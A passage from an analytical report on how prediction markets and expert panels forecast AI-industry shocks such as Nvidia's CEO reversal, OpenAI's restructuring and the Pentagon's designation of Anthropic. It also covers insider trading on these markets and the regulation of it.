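| 12 November | Kalshi: Huang testifies to Congress before December | 86% | No |
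| 12 November | Kalshi: Buck is the next chief executive | 37% | No |
| 12 November | Kalshi: Kress is the next chief executive | 19% | No |
| About 14 November | Polymarket: Huang back by 30 November | 5.8% | Yes |
| Before Trump's post | Kalshi: Trump calls for reinstatement before December | 20% | Yes |
| 22 November, evening | Polymarket: Huang is the next chief executive | 11% | Yes |

Huang testified on 3 December, as PBS News reported in *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). An 86% price on an event that doesn't happen is as large an error as a 14% price on one that does, but a hearing held a few days later than expected is not very newsworthy. The table is still not a fair sample, because its ten rows depend on only a few underlying events.

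Choosing cases for their outcomes can make prices look wrong even when every price is right. Someone who follows twenty independent contracts priced at 11% has a 90% chance of seeing at least one pay out. If the two Nvidia contracts had not been chosen this way, they would suggest that the prices were too low. An observer might start out thinking it equally likely that the prices were right and that the true chances were twice as high. Each surprise is twice as likely under the second theory, so after both the observer should favour it by four to one. Selection removes most of that evidence, and Bartlett and O'Hara's larger sample points towards overpricing.

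A fair test would choose its contracts before anyone knew the results. One list could include every contract on a chief executive's departure that was open a day after the company disclosed an investigation or a scandal. It could use the price at that moment and a deadline about two months away, and count each crisis once. A second list could include every contract on an ousted leader's return, with prices taken a week after the exit. If fifty contracts on the first list traded at 16% and those prices were accurate, about eight should pay out. If about sixteen did, traders would probably be underestimating the risk by half. Two or three cases would be too few to detect an error of that size.

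### How a secret reaches a price

Shalev (2026) notes in *Someone could pocket $261,000 on a Kalshi bet on Huang’s Return* that Nvidia's regulatory filing dates the event to 22 November but became public at 8:57 on Monday morning. Trump told CNBC that he had persuaded the board on Sunday. Several people therefore probably knew or strongly expected the result for some hours while contracts on it cost less than 20 cents.

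Their knowledge can affect the price only through orders, and whoever takes the other side of an order does not know who placed it. The economists Lawrence Glosten and Paul Milgrom analysed this problem in 1985. Suppose a dealer puts the chance of Huang's return at 11% and believes that one order in ten comes from someone who knows the answer, while the rest are purchases or sales at random. If Huang is coming back, the next order is a purchase 55% of the time (the informed 10% plus half of the other 90%). If he isn't, it is a purchase 45% of the time. After one purchase the dealer should put the chance at:

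(0.11 × 0.55) / (0.11 × 0.55 + 0.89 × 0.45) ≈ 0.13

Each further purchase multiplies the odds by 0.55/0.45, so eleven more purchases than sales would take the price past 50%. If the dealer thinks only one order in a hundred is informed, it would take about 105. The more sellers suspect that buyers know something, the faster a secret moves the price. Many people bet on famous names for fun, so sellers had good reason to assume that few buyers had inside knowledge.

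The Kalshi figures fit the slow case. Shalev reports that buyers spent $517,036 on Huang's contract between Friday's close and 8:55 on Monday morning, and that the price rose from about 11 to 17 cents. At an average of 14 cents, they bought about 3.7 million contracts, and sellers risked about $3.2 million. Selling was reasonable, since most of what the sellers could see pointed to a long search for a successor.

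The same newsletter reports a purchase of 300,000 contracts for $39,000, all within one second, at 4:10 on Sunday afternoon. The purchase came before Trump's public call and about seventeen hours before the filing appeared. Shalev does not identify the buyer, and the size and timing of the purchase do not establish what the buyer knew.

### A trader who explained his reasons

A bigger winner, Edwin Dorsey, has said publicly how he reached his view. Dorsey, a former hedge-fund worker who traded on Kalshi as "Kenobi", made $927,769 on Nvidia contracts. According to TheFutureParty's *Kalshi’s Kenobi Reveals Himself* (2026), which quotes Bloomberg, he had noticed that Nvidia's executives looked displeased in photographs from a meeting about Huang's removal, and that the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, seemed to change his tone about Huang on television.

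Haines (2026), in *Edwin Dorsey Kalshi Nvidia Profits*, reports that Dorsey staked about $130,000 on Huang's return and made $878,000 from it, and that the rest of his profit came from bets against other candidates. These figures imply roughly a million contracts at an average of 13 cents. At that price, the bet could be worth making even if Dorsey thought a return unlikely. If his clues raised the true chance to 20%, the bet would lose four times in five and still earn about $70,000 on average.

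A bet bought at 13 cents wins by luck about one time in eight, so this one win is weak evidence that photographs of executives predict board decisions. Dorsey made nearly $2 million on Kalshi during the year, almost half of it from this crisis. CBS News' *Kalshi trader won $927,000 predicting Jensen Huang's return to Nvidia* reports that he is now betting on Huang to stay, which is a better test. Haines puts the new stake at nearly $64,000 and the market's chance of an exit by the end of 2027 at 50%. The ordinary rate for departures of any kind would give about 12%.

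*When Content Becomes Confidential*, from the law firm Seward & Kissel, distinguishes between ways to make money on a prediction market, including combining public information better than others do and knowing the future because you control it. Someone who works near the people in control can also know the future without deciding it. Dorsey says his method was to combine public information, which anyone with a television could have tried.

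### Suspicious timing and what it proves

Other winners have not explained their bets. Bubblemaps, a firm that analyses cryptocurrency transactions, found 16 new Polymarket accounts that together made more than $340,000 on Huang's return. Raw Story's *'Time to shut them down'* (2026), citing *The Wall Street Journal*, says their owners funded five on 16 November and the other eleven on 23 November, hours before the announcement. All 16 bet only on Nvidia. One account, which started soon after 2 am on 23 November, spent nearly $2,700 and received about $49,000.

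Bubblemaps grouped the accounts by similar trading patterns, not by payments between them, and the *Journal* could not identify the owners. Verbalaitis (2026), in *‘Suspicious’ Polymarket Accounts Cash In on Sex-Mad CEO’s Return*, adds that unusual timing alone does not prove advance knowledge. The group of five started trading six days before the date Nvidia gives for the decision, so their owners can hardly have known of the decision itself, though they might have heard of talks. Public Citizen, a consumer watchdog, asked for an investigation into several bets but acknowledged that there was no way to know whether any were based on inside information.

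Analysts who start from the winning accounts will nearly always find something suspicious. A scandal draws new users who open an account, bet on that subject and stop, and whatever the outcome, some of them will have bet on it. It would be more informative to check whether new accounts made up a larger share of the money on Huang than of the money on Buck or Kress, who lost. Fan and colleagues found that, on average, following new accounts did not improve on the market price, so outsiders have little reason to copy them.

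### A market that knew about the statement on AI risk

The clearest example of insider activity comes from Manifold, a prediction market that used play money. On 20 May 2023, a user opened three markets there on whether another well-known letter or statement about AI risk would appear by the end of May, June or July. The user already knew that the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, was collecting signatures for one. On 30 May, the Center published its one-sentence statement about the risk of extinction from AI. Its signers included Sam Altman and the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

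Traders with no special knowledge quickly took the May market from its starting price of 50% to 10%. Within days, several people who had seen the letter, the list of signatories or the planned date were buying Yes. Some agreed not to push the price above 55% so they could keep buying cheaply. They also filled the comments with jokes, and some users came to believe the price was high only because of the jokes.

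One of the site's best traders saw through this and was 95% sure that someone had inside information. On 29 May he put the chance of a statement by the end of the month at 55%, and by June or July at 90% to 95%. He then bought No in the May market and lost. He could infer from the insiders' trades that a statement was coming but not when, because they had bet on all three deadlines.

The Center asked the market's creator to delete the market, fearing a leak before it had signatories and press material ready, but Manifold declined. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, later argued that the harm a premature release would have done to public understanding outweighed the benefit of a better forecast. As a compromise, one signatory waited until the statement was on the web, then bought immediately. Her purchase raised the price from 59% to 92%, 24 minutes before the Center announced the statement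 on Twitter.

### Staff of AI companies, and the rules

AI companies have since found similar behaviour with real money. OpenAI dismissed an employee who had "used confidential OpenAI information in connection with external prediction markets", according to an internal message from Fidji Simo, then its head of applications. Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*, which quotes *Wired*'s report of February 2026, notes that OpenAI did not name the employee or disclose the trades. Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* mentions 77 suspect positions in 60 cryptocurrency wallets. According to VCPost's *OpenAI Fires Employee Over Alleged Polymarket Insider Trading* (2026), these include a new wallet's bet on Altman's return in November 2023 and bets from 13 wallets shortly before OpenAI launched a web browser. OpenAI has confirmed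 only the one dismissal, and any of the suspect positions may simply have been lucky.

The first criminal case accusing an employee of a listed company of insider trading on a prediction market involves Google. Sidley's *Prediction Market “Insider Trading” Revisited* (2026) reports that on 27 May 2026 prosecutors unsealed charges against Michele Spagnuolo, a Google software engineer based in Switzerland. They allege, but have not proved, that he made about $1.2 million on Polymarket by using confidential data to predict Google's list of the year's top searches. Other traders suspected that the account belonged to an insider before the government investigated, according to Morrison Foerster's *DOJ and CFTC Bring Parallel Insider Trading Actions*.

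US law allows traders to know more than others. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates these exchanges, relies on a general ban on fraud in section 6(c)(1) of the Commodity Exchange Act and its own Regulation 180.1. The alleged offence is breaking a duty to the employer who owned the information. The same theory would apply to a director who bet on a secret board vote, but not to someone who drew conclusions from photographs, because that person would owe nobody such a duty. Debevoise's *DOJ and CFTC Bring First-Ever Prediction Markets Insider Trading Charge* (2026) reads the case as a sign that the authorities will also pursue trades made abroad.

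The theory's weak point is that it treats the contracts as swaps, a kind of financial derivative. Davis Wright Tremaine's *DOJ and CFTC Bring Another Insider Trading Case Involving Prediction Markets* (2026) explains that the CFTC argues they qualify because their value depends on events with economic consequences. The return of Nvidia's chief executive clearly has such consequences, and Shalev records that the shares were up 34.8% that morning. The economic consequences of a list of popular searches are less obvious. Quantcha's *Are Prediction Markets Taming Election Uncertainty?* reports that in August 2026 the CFTC proposed writing event contracts into the definition of a swap. The rule would settle the point if it takes effect.

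Exchanges themselves also punish users. Fortune (2026) reports that Kalshi suspended a video editor for two years and fined him $20,000 over bets on his employer's videos. Scripps News' *Kalshi bans ex-Congressman George Santos for life, alleging insider trading* (2026) reports that the ban was over bets on whether Santos would attend the State of the Union address. Gouker's *Kalshi, Utah, And The Consequences Of Playing Chicken With States* (2026) reports that the US Senate passed a bill in November against bets on death, assassination and war, a list that does not include a chief executive's job.

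How firmly the CFTC will enforce its rules is uncertain. *What The Heck Is Going On At The CFTC?* (Gouker, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that agency staff were told to retract an analysis of suspiciously timed oil trades after referring it for investigation.

### Do insiders improve forecasts?

Prediction markets have courted people with inside information on the grounds that their bets add a "signal", as Gizmodo puts it. This argument is strongest for institutional shocks, because outsiders don't know the date. If people who know it are barred from trading, prices will still imply a probability of about 1% during the three days that matter.

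The market price gave only a faint signal before Huang's return. It rose from 11% to 17%, which multiplied the probability of what happened by about 1.5. That is a gain of 0.6 bits, about a fifth of the 3.2 bits that certainty would have required, and part of it came from Trump's public call and from traders like Dorsey.

In the market on the AI statement, insiders held the price down on purpose, even though Manifold had no rule against them and the winnings were worthless. Insiders profit from the gap between the price and the truth, so they earn less if they inform the public too early. This market counts against the argument, open to supporters of insider trading, that the law makes insiders trade timidly and that open trading would reveal more.

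Insiders also drive away the people they trade against. The dealer in the earlier example, who expects one informed order in ten, should buy at 9 cents and sell at 13 to avoid losing money. With three informed orders in ten, the prices become 6 and 19 cents. Ordinary traders then pay more to correct a wrong price, so fewer will do it. With a spread that wide, Polymarket would also stop showing the midpoint.

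Trading on inside knowledge also harms employers. Google limits access to its search rankings before publication because an early leak would reduce their commercial value, according to the complaint that Debevoise summarises. A board that fears leaks can tell fewer people what it is considering. The directors then get less advice, and less inside information reaches any market.

How much the public gains depends on how long a decision stays secret. According to the dates in Nvidia's filing, its decision stayed secret for less than two days, so even a perfectly informed market price would have given outsiders less than two days' warning. A market could give more warning of plans that take weeks to prepare, but if the price exposed a plan, the plan's targets might stop it.

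## Reversals of company structure and government policy

The boards of OpenAI and Nvidia decided mostly in private who would lead the companies. Two other shocks came from conflicts covered in the news, so forecasters had more information. OpenAI announced a plan to end nonprofit control of its business, then dropped it four months later. The US defence secretary gave Anthropic an ultimatum and carried out his threat three days later.

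### OpenAI's plan and its retreat

OpenAI began as a nonprofit and later set up a company to raise money. The nonprofit's board governed the company, and the nonprofit was entitled to all profits above a cap on investors' returns, which for some was 100 times their stake. Reuters reported in September 2024 that OpenAI was working on a plan to end the board's control, and OpenAI published the plan in December. The business would become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must consider a stated mission as well as shareholders' interests. According to Fortune (2024), OpenAI's board said the change would also help the nonprofit raise funds.

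On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that its nonprofit would stay in control after all. Altman told employees that the decision followed talks with civic leaders and the attorneys general of California and Delaware, according to Fortune (2025). Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control* explains that either attorney general could have blocked the original plan. Wildeford suspects in *Tuesday Links #14* that they told OpenAI they would not permit it. OpenAI kept the rest of the plan, and on 28 October 2025 the business became a public benefit corporation without profit caps.

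Unlike the dismissal of 2023, this shock was the subject of an existing forecasting question. Metaculus' *Before 2026, will OpenAI's commercial operations cease to be governed* (2024) opened on 13 January 2024, eight months before Reuters' report, and asked whether the nonprofit board would stop governing the company's commercial operations. In December 2024, 33 forecasters put the chance at 90%. By November 2025, it had fallen to 2.5% among 70 forecasters.

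The 90% was hard to justify even without hindsight. For the board to lose control before 2026, two attorneys general had to consent, the courts had to stay out of the way, and OpenAI had to agree terms with its investors in time. If each of these four steps had a 90% chance and they were independent, the chance of all four was:

0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66

An overall probability of 90% would have required a probability of about 97% for each step. The steps were probably linked, since approval in one state would have made approval in the other more likely, so 66% may be too low. But the forecasters seem to have relied mostly on the company's announced intention.

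Metaculus forecasters were also slow to react to a warning. Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and gave it $44 million, had sued to stop its conversion to a for-profit company. In March 2025 a judge refused to block the conversion before a trial, but said Musk's case looked strong if he had the right to bring it. The price of the largest Manifold market on the conversion fell sharply, while the Metaculus forecast did not. Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI Nonprofit Buyout* asked whether Manifold's traders were overreacting or Metaculus forecasters were not paying attention. OpenAI backed away from its conversion plan two months after the ruling.

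Manifold's traders were right about the direction, though the attorneys general seem to have mattered more than the lawsuit. The two are connected, because the attorneys general could use the judge's remarks in their own reviews, as Astral Codex Ten had pointed out. The sites' designs may explain part of the difference between their forecasts. The Metaculus median can stay high because most forecasters have not logged in to update, while one attentive trader can move Manifold's price.

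### One restructuring, opposite answers

When OpenAI completed the restructuring in October 2025, traders on different sites were holding contracts that gave opposite answers about it.

| Question | What counts as Yes | Forecast after completion |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, before 2026 | The nonprofit board no longer governs OpenAI's commercial operations | 2.5% |
| Manifold, by the end of 2025 | The core business is a for-profit corporation and a nonprofit board no longer controls it | 38%, then 4% to 9% |
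| Manifold, before 2026 | The for-profit arm shuts down or separates from the nonprofit | 11% |
| Polymarket, by the end of 2025 | OpenAI takes any fully for-profit form, including a public benefit corporation | 99.9% |

Polymarket's contract would resolve Yes even if OpenAI only removed its profit caps, so traders did not need to know who controlled the company. The retreat of May 2025 was hardly a reversal for them, because OpenAI kept the nonprofit in control but confirmed that the caps would go. Someone who watched only that contract could have missed the year's biggest change in OpenAI's governance.

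The outcome of the market in the second row depended on the meaning of "control". Manifold's *OpenAI to become a for-profit by EOY?* could resolve YES only if a nonprofit board no longer controlled the business. On 28 October the press reported that the nonprofit would have a "controlling stake" of 26%. The market's creator said the condition would be met if the board had only indirect control through its shares, and the market stood at 38%. A trader then posted the terms published by Delaware's attorney general, which give the nonprofit the sole power to appoint the new company's directors and the power to remove them. Others agreed that this was control by any ordinary meaning, and the price fell to 4%. The next day the creator said the condition had not been met.

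OpenAI did nothing new while the market's probability fell from 38% to 4%. Traders read a document more closely and guessed how the market's creator would interpret it. Even after the creator's statement, Manifold showed 9% at one point, perhaps because the creator had already changed position once.

"Control" could mean at least three things: managing the company directly, as the nonprofit's board did before the restructuring; choosing the people who manage it, as the board did afterwards; or owning shares, of which the nonprofit then held 26%. The Fletcher School concludes from the 26% figure that the board gave up nearly three quarters of its control. That reading is weak, because a body that can replace every director has far more power than an ordinary owner of 26%. But the reading would have supported a Yes under the creator's first statement.

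Critics had noticed the ambiguity in May. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Claims Nonprofit Will Retain Nominal Control*, quotes the podcaster Rob Wiblin's warning that "nonprofit control" was vague and that extra voting shares would give the nonprofit much less control than running the company. Axios' *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman* (2025) notes that the nonprofit board could in theory dismiss Altman again, as in 2023, but considers this extremely unlikely because he now has much more influence over it. A forecast of 2.5% that the board would stop governing is therefore weak evidence of how independently it will govern. OpenAI says that the nonprofit "governs" the new company, the same verb the Metaculus question uses.

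A better question would have asked who could appoint and remove the operating company's directors on 31 December 2025. Anyone could have answered it from the company's charter. But few people would have thought to ask it in January 2024, before anyone had proposed a second board.

Forecasts about money were no easier to judge. On the day of the retreat, Obsolete correctly predicted that the profit caps would disappear. It also predicted that investors would not reclaim the $26.6 billion they could demand back if the nonprofit kept control, that the nonprofit would receive tens of billions for giving up the caps, and that it would spend most of this money on OpenAI's services for other organisations. The nonprofit did receive a large stake, but Obsolete later described the loss of the caps as enormous and only slightly offset by extra shares. The last prediction can only be checked after years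 of spending. Obsolete gave no probability for any of the four predictions, so readers cannot calculate a Brier score or log score for them.

The most accurate estimate came from Manifold's *What stake will OpenAI's non-profit have in its for-profit arm, if restructured?* Shortly before OpenAI completed its restructuring, the market had only three traders and a price implying 25% of the shares, one percentage point below the outcome. With so few traders, this is closer to an informed guess than to a market forecast.

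### The Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic

Anthropic's contracts prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or "lethal autonomous warfare". In January 2026, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to require AI suppliers to allow "any lawful use". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes the following dates up to 6 March from the appeals court's opinion, except those of the 27 February announcement and the 5 March press reports.

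| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 February | Hegseth meets Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and demands acceptance by 27 February |
| 26 February | Anthropic refuses |
| 27 February | Hegseth announces that he is directing the department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk |
| 3 March | Hegseth signs a formal determination |
| 4 March | Anthropic receives the notice by email |
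| 5 March | The press reports the formal designation |
| 6 March | The department's chief information officer orders the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days |
| August | A federal court in California rules against a parallel designation |
| 25 September | A federal appeals court in Washington upholds the department's decision, 2–1 |
| 13 October | Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear the case |

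*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that the California court found the parallel designation, made under a different law, to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. The majority of the appeals court in Washington held that the department had "ample support" for its view of the risk. Anthropic argues in its petition that this ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The ruling still stood in mid-November.

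The government had never before given this label to an American company, so a forecaster who counted past cases at the start of the year would have found none. The known forecasts all date from after the quarrel had become news. Manifold's *What will happen between Anthropic and the Pentagon?* was open by 23 February, the day before the meeting. Its traders could bet on several outcomes at once, and at one point around the end of February the prices were:

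| Outcome by 1 July 2026 | Price |
|---|---|
| The Pentagon designates Anthropic a supply-chain risk | 97% |
| Another company's language model is available on classified Pentagon networks | 97% |
| The government uses the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic | 13% |
| Anthropic agrees to "all lawful use" | 12% |
| More than ten employees say publicly that they are leaving over the conflict | 3% |

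The Defense Production Act lets a president direct private industry for national defence. By then, two other options had resolved Yes: that the Pentagon would cancel Anthropic's contract and that Trump would comment publicly on the conflict.

Traders set the 97% price on designation after Hegseth had already announced it, so the figure is less impressive than it looks. The option had even resolved Yes before Anthropic pointed out that the government had not formally adopted the designation. The creator then asked Manifold's moderators to reopen the option until someone reported that the legal paperwork existed. Traders who had correctly predicted the announcement had to wait another week, and they would have been wrong under the same wording if the deadline had been 28 February.

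Polymarket listed contracts on how the dispute might end. *Anthropic's “supply chain risk” designation removed by...?* pays out if the government withdraws the designation or a final court ruling invalidates it. Temporary court blocks and guidance that lets agencies ignore the label do not count. The contract drew only 83 traders, who exchanged about $13,000. *Will Anthropic make a deal with the Pentagon by...?* drew 777 traders and $115,000. At one point its two open deadlines were priced at 13% and 28%, after an earlier deadline had passed without a deal.

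A court victory for Anthropic would have paid out on the first contract but not, on its own, on the second. A new agreement to supply the Pentagon could have paid out on the second but not the first, if the department left the label formally in place. Neither price therefore measured how likely the dispute was to end.

The removal contract also refers to "the" designation, although two courts reviewed separate designations under separate laws. If a contract of this kind was still open in August, some traders could have argued that the California ruling invalidated the designation, and others that the designation under review in Washington remained. The contract's resolution would then have depended on how Polymarket's voters interpreted "the designation".

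### The legal forecast and the commercial forecast

In early March, prediction markets gave the designation a 28% chance of sticking, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*. The legal case for optimism was that the government had undermined its own arguments. It planned to keep using Claude for six months even though it considered the product dangerous, and it had signed a similar contract with OpenAI, which suggested that it could accept Anthropic's terms.

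The majority in Washington was unconvinced. Nine months after the 28% estimate, one designation stands and a court has ruled against the other. If one surviving designation counts as sticking, the forecast's log score is −1.27, worse than the −0.69 for a forecast of 50%. If both had to survive, its score is −0.33, better than a 50% forecast's.

Suppose each designation had a 28% chance of surviving, independently of the other. The chance that at least one would survive is:

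1 − 0.72² ≈ 0.48

The chance that both would survive is about 8%. So a forecaster with the same low opinion of the government's case could have given 8% or 48%, depending on how many formal designations there would be. That was unknown when traders set the price, because none had been issued yet, and few people would have thought to ask. Events have gone against the 28% forecast so far, but outcomes with a 28% chance happen more than a quarter of the time.

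On 20 November, Morse (2026) argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Morse does not say in how many comparable cases the losing party asked for a rehearing. Three reversals in six such cases would make the forecast reasonable, but three in thirty would be a rate of only 10%. The three cases do show that the full court is willing to overrule its own panels on questions of this kind.

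The commercial forecast concerned how much the designation would hurt Anthropic. Because the company was privately held, Astral Codex Ten used a contract on the site Ventuals meant to track Anthropic's value when it goes public. The implied value fell from about $550 billion to $475 billion on the news and returned to $550 billion within a day or two.

The size of the fall gives a rough idea of what traders feared. Hegseth had said that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Read literally, this would have cut Anthropic off from Amazon and Microsoft, which have military contracts and supply much of its computing power. If losing them would have destroyed 80% of Anthropic's value, or $440 billion, a 17% chance of that loss would explain the whole $75 billion fall.

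On Anthropic's own reading, the designation covered only the use of Claude in work for the Pentagon. Astral Codex Ten estimated the business at risk at about 5% of the company's total in government contracts and another 5% from contractors. If the company's value fell in proportion, a 28% chance of losing that business would cost:

0.28 × 0.10 × $550 billion ≈ $15 billion

The quick recovery suggests that traders came to favour the narrow reading. Amazon, Google and Microsoft were also large investors in Anthropic and had good reason to lobby for it. The dispute also brought free publicity, and Claude rose from 120th in Apple's app store in January to first. The price could have returned to its starting level because a gain offset a real loss, so the recovery does not prove that the designation was harmless.

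A second market recovered less than the first, although Astral Codex Ten treats the two alike. The price of a Polymarket contract on whether Anthropic would reach a valuation of at least $500 billion in 2026 fell from 90% to 76% and then rose to 83%, regaining half of the loss. Traders then put the chance of falling short at 17%, compared with 10% before the announcement.

The commercial forecast has held up better than the other. Fortune reported in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure* that Anthropic filed to go public on 26 October, a month after the government won the appeal in Washington. A company that had lost its main suppliers of computing power could hardly have done that. The forecast succeeded despite the ruling because it depended mainly on the designation's scope and much less on whether judges would uphold it.

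The legal forecast was also less useful to Anthropic's customers than it seems. The order of 6 March gave the department until 2 September, 180 days, to remove Claude, and the appeals court ruled 23 days after that deadline. The forecast gave the probability that the order would eventually survive in court, but a Pentagon contractor deciding in March whether to rely on Claude needed to know if the order would be in force that summer.

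### Milestones, deciders and dates

Three features of these cases might explain how much warning forecasters could give: public milestones, the number of people who have to agree, and a date set by an outside party.

| | OpenAI's restructuring | The Pentagon's designation | The appeals court's ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public milestones | Several over ten months | An ultimatum and a refusal within three days | Court filings |
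| Who had to agree | OpenAI's board, two attorneys general and investors | The defence secretary | Two of three judges |
| Date set in advance | End of 2025, by an investor | 27 February, by the secretary himself | None |
| Forecast | 90% in December 2024 that the board would lose control | A market open at least four days before the announcement | 28% that the designation would stand |

Milestones helped forecasters less than one might expect. OpenAI's restructuring had the most milestones, yet the Metaculus forecast of December 2024 was badly wrong. Each public step informed forecasters but also gave someone a chance to object. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Restructure Paves Way for IPO and AI Spending Spree* (2025) reports that OpenAI had hoped for a fairly straightforward conversion before the opposition formed. When many people have to agree, a sudden surprise is less likely, but the announced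 plan is also less likely to go through unchanged. The analogy with diplomatic talks, where prices usually gave good warning, therefore fits the conversion to a public benefit corporation better than the question of control.

When one person decides, the forecasting problem is almost the reverse. Nobody could veto Hegseth's decision beforehand, so the main uncertainty was whether he was bluffing. But an ultimatum needs a deadline to be effective, and Hegseth kept to his. Outsiders therefore had better information about timing than they had before OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. Only a handful of people made that decision too, but they had to keep it secret, while Hegseth's threat could work only if Anthropic knew about it.

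Deadlines set by outsiders can help forecasters predict when a change will happen. According to Wildeford, SoftBank, a Japanese investor, had promised OpenAI $40 billion but could cut this to $20 billion if the company did not convert by the end of 2025. That gave OpenAI a strong reason to finish by December, and it finished in October. Traders who had bet on a conversion by 31 March 2025 in an earlier Polymarket contract lost, and the contract's last trades put the chance near zero. Investors can extend their deadlines, though, so these dates are less firm than a central bank's calendar.

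Even when a court date is known, the outcome can be very uncertain. The trial of Musk's lawsuit began on 27 April 2026, with a result due within weeks. The next day Kalshi's traders gave Musk a 60% chance of winning. By 2 May, after he had testified for three days, they gave him about 34%, and the price later recovered to 40% (Briefs). The court dismissed the suit in May, according to Kalshi. Wiblin had put Musk's chance at 45% more than a year earlier, so the traders did only slightly better than one careful reader of the court papers. Market prices before central-bank meetings are far more accurate, probably because central bankers hint at their decisions in advance, which judges try to avoid.

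US rules on chip exports are another case. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell China its H20 chip, which the company had designed to comply with earlier limits. On 14 July Nvidia announced that officials had assured it they would grant the licences. The president and a few officials could make that decision, they had published no timetable, and the most important conversations took place in private. The comparison implies that prices on a deadline ladder would have given some information about whether the reversal would happen, because Nvidia was lobbying openly, but very little about the month. Testing this would require prices for at least two deadlines from May and June 2025, before the announcement.

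## What expert panels and surveys asked, and how they scored

People on an exchange can bet only on listed events, and contracts on a shock often open after the crisis has begun. The organisers of an expert panel choose their questions beforehand, so the questions are evidence of what they thought worth forecasting. Three large AI forecasting projects have published enough to compare their questions with the results.

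### The participants

The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies forecasting methods, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022. The institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 80 superforecasters (people who were among the most accurate in earlier forecasting contests) and 89 experts took part over four months. The institute rewarded accurate forecasts and written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

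AI Digest, a website about AI trends, ran a survey around the end of 2024 on what would happen by the end of 2025. It had 421 participants, according to Epoch AI, a research group that helped analyse the results. Most were recruited through social media and a newsletter. Nearly three quarters had some professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Three quarters saw a more than 10% chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as human extinction. These views are common among people who work on AI safety but much rarer elsewhere.

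The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which has surveyed specialists about once a month since June 2025. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that 339 experts completed at least one of the first three surveys. They were 76 computer scientists, 76 employees of AI companies, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. Sixty superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions. Each survey has five or six questions. Experts who complete every survey earn $2,000 a year, plus any prizes for accuracy.

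### One question in fifty-one

The table sorts the questions by what their answers depend on. Capability questions depend on what AI systems can do. Questions on adoption and money depend on how much people use AI, what they spend on it and how it affects jobs and growth. Institutional questions depend on who controls an AI developer, how it is structured, or what a government lets it do. The last column holds everything else, from public opinion to life expectancy.

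| Questions | Capability | Adoption and money | Institutional change | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Digest survey for 2025 (11) | 9 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| LEAP Waves 1–3, 2025 (18) | 6 | 11 | 0 | 1 |
| LEAP Wave 4, late 2025 (5) | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| LEAP Wave 8, April–May 2026 (6) | 4 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| LEAP Wave 9, May–June 2026 (6) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| LEAP Wave 10, June–July 2026 (5) | 0 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
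| Total (51) | 20 | 18 | 1 | 12 |

The count covers every questionnaire item, including open-ended ones, for the first three waves, and the subjects that the institute reported for the later waves. The table leaves out Waves 5 to 7. One of these dealt with security and geopolitics, so the panel's true share of institutional questions may be higher.

Only one of the 51 questions was institutional. It was in Wave 9 and concerned governments restricting the release of an AI model. A looser rule would raise the count to seven. It would add four questions on how OpenAI would rate the dangers of its own models, since those ratings are company decisions, one on democracies becoming authoritarian, and one on barriers to adoption that had "restrictive regulations" among its eight options. None of the 51 questions is about who will run or own an AI developer, or whether a government will nationalise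 one.

The 2022 tournament had 172 questions, of which 38 had known answers by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the subjects of those 38 as bioweapons, renewable energy, carbon capture, nuclear weapons, AI benchmarks and other indicators of AI progress. Control of AI developers is not on that list or among the questions the institute highlights for 2030, such as whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say that artificial general intelligence exists.

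The newer surveys have kept to similar subjects. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* lists the topics of the next AI Digest survey as benchmark scores, revenues, public opinion and "uplift", or how much AI improves what people can do. The survey closed on 25 January 2026, about a month before the Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* covers Wave 10 of LEAP, which was about disease, life expectancy, economic growth, the value of chatbots to their users and life satisfaction.

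### Accuracy on capability

Participants in the 2022 tournament greatly underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the actual outcomes on four questions, and experts in the relevant field gave 24.6%. Three of the questions were about AI performance on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and the fourth was about when AI would achieve a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The Olympiad result, in July 2025, surprised both groups most. Superforecasters had given it a 2.3% probability and experts 8.6%.

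Across all 38 questions, however, the two groups were almost equally accurate, partly because both were too optimistic about green technology. Both did far better than educated members of the public. But on average, individual participants did not beat either a formula that assumed no change or one that extended the existing trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but the medians still did not clearly beat the trend formula.

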